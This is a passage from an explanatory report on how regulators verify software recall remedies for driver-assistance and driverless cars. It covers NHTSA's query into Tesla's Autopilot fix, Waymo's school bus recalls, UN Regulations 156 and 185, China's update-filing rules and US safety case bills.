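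Warning counts are harder to interpret than crash counts. If warnings rose from ten to 15 per 1,000 miles after the update, for example, the software might be catching lapses it used to miss, which was the remedy's purpose, or drivers might be paying less attention. If the rate later fell to eight, drivers might have become more careful, they might have learned to touch the wheel just in time, or Tesla might have relaxed the checks. NHTSA asked for the dates of later changes and the reasons for them, which would help it rule out the last explanation.

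Investigators could resolve some of this by examining warnings and crashes together. If a hazard was visible for ten seconds and the car warned the driver two seconds before impact, the warning came too late. If the car gave no warning, the monitoring had probably judged an inattentive driver to be attentive. NHTSA could also repeat its earlier analysis of frontal crashes, this time for updated cars. Before the recall, an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to react in 54% of the crashes NHTSA could measure. A clear fall in that share would suggest drivers were watching the road more, and investigators could calculate the share without mileage data.

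The agency also asked how Tesla had tested each part of the remedy on people, and which jobs at the company involved human factors, the study of how people use machines. NHTSA seems to have intended to judge the remedy by crashes, driver behavior and the quality of Tesla's design work together, but it did not set a target for any of them.

### Tesla's position

Tesla has consistently held that the driver is responsible. In its recall report, it called the driver "the operator of the vehicle", who must keep both hands on the wheel and stay attentive. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that the company had repeatedly said Autopilot does not make a car self-driving. Tesla did not immediately comment on the query.

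Tesla also never accepted NHTSA's analysis. It wrote that it was filing the recall to resolve the investigation, "while not concurring" with the analysis, and its *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* calls the recall voluntary. Cruise used very similar language when it recalled its cars over hard braking. NHTSA closed its inquiry into the braking without opening a query into the remedy.

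Koopman told Transport Topics that NHTSA's letter showed the recall had done little to solve Autopilot's problems and was an attempt to pacify the agency. Tesla's wording gives some support to his claim about its motive. His claim that the recall did little goes further than the letter, which reports 20 crashes and one test but no crash rate.

Tesla's answers to NHTSA, originally due on July 1, 2024, do not appear to be public. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01* (2024) moved the deadline for seven of the 17 requests to August 28, because the agency had changed how manufacturers upload documents. Those seven covered the design of all five parts of the remedy, Tesla's use of human factors and the updates outside the recall. NHTSA (2024) then allowed another week for attachments about those updates, after Tesla reported technical difficulties.

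### A query without a published result

An undated copy of the agency's records on another website, *NHTSA Investigations*, lists the query as open. It was made in late July 2025 or later, because it shows NHTSA's inquiry into Waymo's gate collisions as closed. NHTSA does not appear to have published a closing document or a finding on the Autopilot remedy by early December 2026, more than 31 months after the query began, although the target was eight months. If the Waymo query takes as long, it will still be open in June 2029.

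In 2026 NHTSA closed a different Tesla inquiry, which is easy to confuse with the one into the Autopilot remedy. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported on July 2 that the agency had ended a preliminary evaluation of cars that slowed suddenly for no clear reason. NHTSA cited "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers" and added that the closure was not a finding that no defect exists.

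NHTSA has not explained why the Autopilot query has taken so long. The delay makes any answer less useful, because Tesla can keep changing the software. If NHTSA found in 2027 that the December 2023 update was inadequate, the finding would apply to a version that few owners are likely to be using, although the agency could still require a further remedy if the defect remained.

### What applies to a fleet with one owner

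NHTSA could reuse much of its Tesla letter in the Waymo query. Instead of weekly Autopilot mileage, it could request the number of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars met each week, by software version. NHTSA already had this kind of request in May 2024, but in December 2025 it asked Waymo only for each car's lifetime total of encounters. The letter's questions about updates outside the recall also apply, since Waymo made further school bus fixes in 2026 that it did not report as part of the remedy. If Waymo predicted how much its update would reduce illegal passes, NHTSA could compare the result with that prediction.

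Consent is a problem for Tesla's remedy but not for Waymo's. A Waymo passenger cannot switch off the rule that makes the car wait for a school bus, and Waymo doesn't need an owner's permission to install it. Every car that received the update therefore has the whole remedy until Waymo changes it.

This control makes investigators' work harder. Waymo updated all its cars within 12 days, which left almost no time to compare updated cars with others. Tesla's update was installed more slowly, so cars without it could serve as a comparison group for months. Waymo's cars are also harder to test. NHTSA's staff can buy a Tesla, cover its camera and drive it on a test track, but they would need Waymo's cooperation to run the same kind of test on a robotaxi, including access to remote assistance if the car needs it.

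Waymo's remote assistants are the closest equivalent to Tesla's drivers, since one of them gave a wrong answer that led a car to pass a stopped bus in January 2026. Their performance should be much easier to measure than that of Tesla's drivers. Waymo can record each question and answer, have someone else check the answer against the video, and calculate a weekly error rate. Tesla can't do this for most lapses of attention, partly because drivers choose whether to share cabin camera data. If Waymo finds too many errors, it can retrain the assistants or change their instructions, whereas Tesla can only send its customers another warning or restrict when they use Autopilot.

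## Approval before release: United Nations and Chinese rules on vehicle software updates

US manufacturers certify their own vehicles. In many other countries, a government authority must confirm that a new type of vehicle meets the rules before the manufacturer can sell it, a procedure known as type approval. An update can change how a car drives years after its approval, so United Nations rules now extend part of the check to software updates. China has its own system, in which carmakers file information about updates with the government.

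### What UN Regulation 156 requires

UN Regulation 156 took effect in January 2021. It applies to cars, trucks, trailers and farm vehicles whose software the manufacturer can update, according to Glama's copy of the official text, *UN Regulation No. 156*. Countries apply it under a 1958 agreement on vehicle rules, which the United States and China have not joined.

An approval authority first examines the manufacturer's software update management system, the procedures the company uses to plan, test, record and deliver updates. If these are satisfactory, the authority issues a certificate valid for up to three years. It can recheck the company at any time and withdraw the certificate. The authority, or a testing organization working for it, also tests a sample vehicle to see whether the manufacturer does what its documents describe. The authority therefore mainly approves how a company handles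 updates and does not normally examine each one.

The regulation links software to approvals through an identification number, the RXSWIN. The X stands for the number of a UN regulation, so the software that matters for steering under Regulation 79 can have its own RXSWIN. An inspector can read it through the car's standard diagnostic port. The manufacturer must keep a register of the software versions each RXSWIN covers, with check codes that reveal any alteration.

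A register like this would help establish which software Waymo's cars were running when they passed the school buses, which the case left open, but it might not answer that completely. The number has to change only if new software leads to an extension of the approval or a new approval, so two releases that behave differently at a stopped bus could have the same number. The register should still list both versions, but the manufacturer has to record only which vehicles an update is meant for, not when each one installed it. If a violation happened during a staged release, an investigator would still need the company's own logs.

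### A school bus update, step by step

Suppose a company runs driverless taxis in a country that applies Regulation 156. It wants to send out a change like Waymo's November 2025 hotfix, which prioritized waiting for a stopped school bus over clearing the way.

| Step | What the manufacturer must do | For the school bus update |
|---|---|---|
| Describe | Record the purpose of the update and the systems it may affect | The car keeps waiting; the change may also affect how it makes way for ambulances |
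| Select vehicles | List the target vehicles and check that their last known hardware and software are compatible | All the taxis, possibly with two generations of sensors |
| Compare with the approval | Decide whether the approval documents need changing and whether earlier test results still apply | Depends on what the approval covered |
| Test | Confirm that the update passed the company's own checks | Resimulation, track tests or whatever else the company's procedures include |
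| Seek an extension, if needed | Notify the authority, which accepts that the vehicle still complies or requires a new test report | The authority could require tests with a stopped bus |
| Install | Make sure a failed installation leaves the car safe, and inform the user | The user can be an employee of the fleet's own manager |

The manufacturer itself assesses whether an update affects the approval, and the amount of outside scrutiny depends on that assessment. If it finds no effect, it records its reasons and releases the software. The authority might see those reasons only at a later audit.

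Either conclusion would be defensible for the hotfix. The change makes the car more cautious, so the company could argue that its earlier test results still apply. An authority that approved the car partly for its ability to make way for ambulances might disagree.

Waymo's August 2025 release, which introduced the fault, would have been a stronger candidate for review because a new prediction method can affect almost everything a car does in traffic. But a reviewer would have found the fault only by testing the car at a stopped school bus in conditions that caused its software to register the car as being in the way.

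None of these steps requires the manufacturer to show that an update cures a defect. The closest requirement is a confirmation that the software "successfully passed verification and validation procedures". Waymo gave NHTSA almost the same assurance in its recall filing. Under these rules, however, an approval authority has already examined how the company validates its software and can demand the records, including for a recall.

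The regulation also defines software as part of a vehicle's electronic control systems, so retraining remote assistants after an error like the wrong "No" in Austin on January 12, 2026, would not count as an update.

### Problems in applying the regulation

Type approval traditionally concerns a vehicle when it goes on sale, but most software updates go to cars that people already own. Governments are still adapting the rules. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that indexes UN working papers, lists a November 2025 plan for numbering approval extensions that takes account of software updates. A May 2026 proposal would let manufacturers obtain separate approvals for the software in new cars and in cars already registered.

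Authorities also disagree about who should do the checking. In March 2026 Germany reported a case in which one authority had certified a company's management system and another had approved the vehicle, which made assessment and enforcement difficult. It proposed that the same authority do both. The UK replied that this would have huge consequences for manufacturers that use several authorities. Several delegations opposed automatic recognition of certificates issued in other countries, which suggests that authorities do not fully trust one another's audits.

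### The UN regulation on automated driving

Regulation 156 covers how a company manages updates. A new regulation, No. 185, will cover how a driverless car should drive. The UN's vehicle rules forum voted for it in June 2026. More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted, all in favour, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Thirteen countries, including the United States and China, voted to add the same rules to a separate 1998 agreement, under which countries do not have to accept one another's approvals.

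Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. In a notice dated July 30, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. The regulation takes effect after that unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object.

The central document is a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes the other main parts of the draft:

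- An auditor checks the manufacturer's safety management system, which UN News (2026) reports must cover the whole life of the driving system.
- The manufacturer shows that its simulations, track tests and road tests are credible.
- Once the cars are in use, the manufacturer monitors them and reports "critical and significant occurrences".
- Each car records safety data about its automated driving.

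Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely on these elements more than on strict pass/fail tests. The European Commission had taken a similar approach in its 2022 rule for fully automated vehicles. It reasoned that these systems are too complex for tests alone, so the manufacturer must also provide documents showing that the system is safe.

The draft also requires a driverless car to obey traffic law, so illegally passing a school bus would break the rules even if the car hit nobody. A company operating near American school buses would presumably need evidence in its safety case that its cars wait for them. If the cars then kept passing buses, the authority could compare the incidents with the safety case.

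However, the authority might not hear about those incidents quickly. Two of the draft's reporting thresholds are an injury that needs medical attention and damage that requires a tow, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US carmakers' group. An illegal pass without contact meets neither threshold. In October 2026 the European Commission presented work on safety indicators that would include near misses and risky behavior, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Illegal passes would fit well among those indicators.

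It is also unclear how large an update must be to need a new review under Regulation 185. In spring 2026 the UN working group put "system updates and thresholds" on a list of topics for later discussion. In October, the Netherlands proposed a management system for AI that would avoid re-approval each time a developer updates a model. Japan, however, raised the concern that when one AI model does the whole driving task, the car's decisions are hard to explain or reproduce. An authority would then struggle to judge from documents alone whether a model update was minor.

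### China's filing rules

On February 25, 2025, China's industry ministry and market regulator issued a notice on vehicle approval, recalls and over-the-air updates, which took effect three days later. The notice covers cars with driver assistance and wireless updates, according to CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission, Recall*, so it was not written mainly for robotaxis.

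In China, carmakers must submit technical details of their driver assistance and updates when they apply to sell a vehicle, Just Auto reported. They must also test and report on safety features, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's notice on approval, recall*. In April 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology met with nearly 60 representatives of major carmakers and its own equipment center to go through the filing requirements, according to SMM's *MIIT automobile producers must fully conduct combined driving assistance test verification*.

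APA Engineering, an engineering company, writes on its website that any software patch for a defect counts as a recall, that critical changes need approval first, and that a carmaker must stop making and selling the affected vehicles until it has solved the problem. This account is stricter than the other summaries, so it is weak evidence of what the notice requires.

In August 2025 the two agencies published a stricter draft. Ge (2025) reported in *China Solicits Feedback on Draft Rules for Intelligent Connected Vehicle Control* that companies would have to file an update before sending it out. The draft would also bar them from sending customers insufficiently tested software or using updates to hide defects. The ban on hiding defects addresses the problem NHTSA raised with Tesla over Autopilot in 2021. Consultation closed in September 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration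 for Market Regulation and Ministry of Industry and Information Technology* still listed the draft as under consideration in June 2026.

China's mandatory standard on vehicle software updates, GB 44496-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Like UN Regulation 156, it requires carmakers to have a system for managing updates.

Chinese regulators treat some wireless updates as recalls. The carmaker Xiaomi recalled more than 116,000 SU7 cars because their highway assistance might not recognize a hazard or warn the driver quickly enough in extreme situations, according to SMM's *Xiaomi EV recalls over 116,000 SU7 vehicles in China over driver-assist safety*. The remedy was an over-the-air update. Xiaomi built some of these cars as late as August 2025, six months after the notice took effect, so the new duties had not kept cars with the defect off the road. But the model went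 on sale before the notice existed, so the recall does not clearly show that the notice failed.

### Arguments over prior approval

The UN Economic Commission for Europe, which hosts the forum for these rules, argues that common rules prevent a patchwork of national rules and give consumers confidence. AAMVA (2026), the association of US motor vehicle administrators, supports the draft's focus on performance. Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, the international motoring federation, is more cautious. In FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), he called the rules a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

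The main advantage of prior approval for verifying a remedy is that the company has to commit to a prediction before it knows the result. An authority could ask for a predicted rate of illegal school bus passes before release, whereas NHTSA requested Waymo's tests and criteria only after the update was in every car.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation makes the most detailed case against prior approval. It argues that no government has the technical capacity to review safety cases in the depth the draft expects, and that the draft sets no time limit for a decision and provides no appeal. It says long reviews would delay technology that improves safety, and heavy documentation could discourage companies from continuously improving their software. The Alliance also doubts that outside testers can cover the full range of real traffic. Its members would bear much of the cost of these reviews.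 It nevertheless supported adopting the global rules, and it accepts safety cases if regulators audit them without holding up release.

Requiring approval before release would delay urgent fixes, which is a serious objection. Waymo began installing its hotfix six days after its committee approved it. At Austin's rate of 1.5 violations a week, a four-week review would have allowed about six more violations there, assuming the fix worked perfectly. But an operator can restrict where its cars drive during the review. Waymo imposed such restrictions on the day of its 2026 flood incident. A regulator could also approve urgent fixes quickly and reserve longer reviews for non-urgent releases, like the one in August 2025.

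Rare faults are harder to detect. An authority that tests a car at 100 stopped buses has only about a 10% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 encounters. A safety case can draw on far more simulated and recorded encounters, but the authority then depends on the company's data, as NHTSA does.

There appears to be no published evidence that either system has caught an inadequate fix before release. Regulation 185 is too new to provide any. Under Regulation 156, authorities must tell one another when they refuse an approval or an extension, so they could in principle count refusals. The useful cases would be those in which a reviewer found that a proposed fix left the dangerous behavior in place, since a refusal over missing paperwork would reveal little.

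### US proposals for safety cases

Representative Robert Latta introduced the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on February 5, 2026. The bill would require developers to prepare a safety case for each version of an automated driving system, with a final NHTSA rule due by September 30, 2027, according to Congress.wiki (2026). Waymo would have needed separate safety cases for the August release and the hotfix if "version" included every software release, but none for either if it meant only a new generation of the system.

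Developers would have to make the safety case available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. Smart Cities Dive reported that Michael Brooks, director of the Center for Auto Safety, objected at a hearing on the draft that companies would not have to submit safety cases routinely. NHTSA might then read one only after something had gone wrong. Representative Gus Bilirakis has offered a substitute text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026). Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

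NHTSA's own proposals are voluntary. Its *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) proposed a program in which companies could choose to have the agency evaluate and oversee their driverless vehicles. In July 2026, the agency began updating its guidance on automated driving, which may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance, work zones and improvements after deployment. The comment period runs until July 31, 2027.

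The US vote for the global rules puts some pressure on the country to adopt them but doesn't set a deadline. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) explains that each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start incorporating some or all of the rules into its own law, or to explain in writing why it cannot. The Alliance argues that NHTSA has no legal power to require approval before release, so Congress would probably have to act first.

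None of these proposals appears to require a manufacturer to show that a recall remedy worked. A mandatory safety case for each release would come closest, because the company would have to argue that the repaired software was safe. NHTSA could then check that argument against how the cars behaved after the release.
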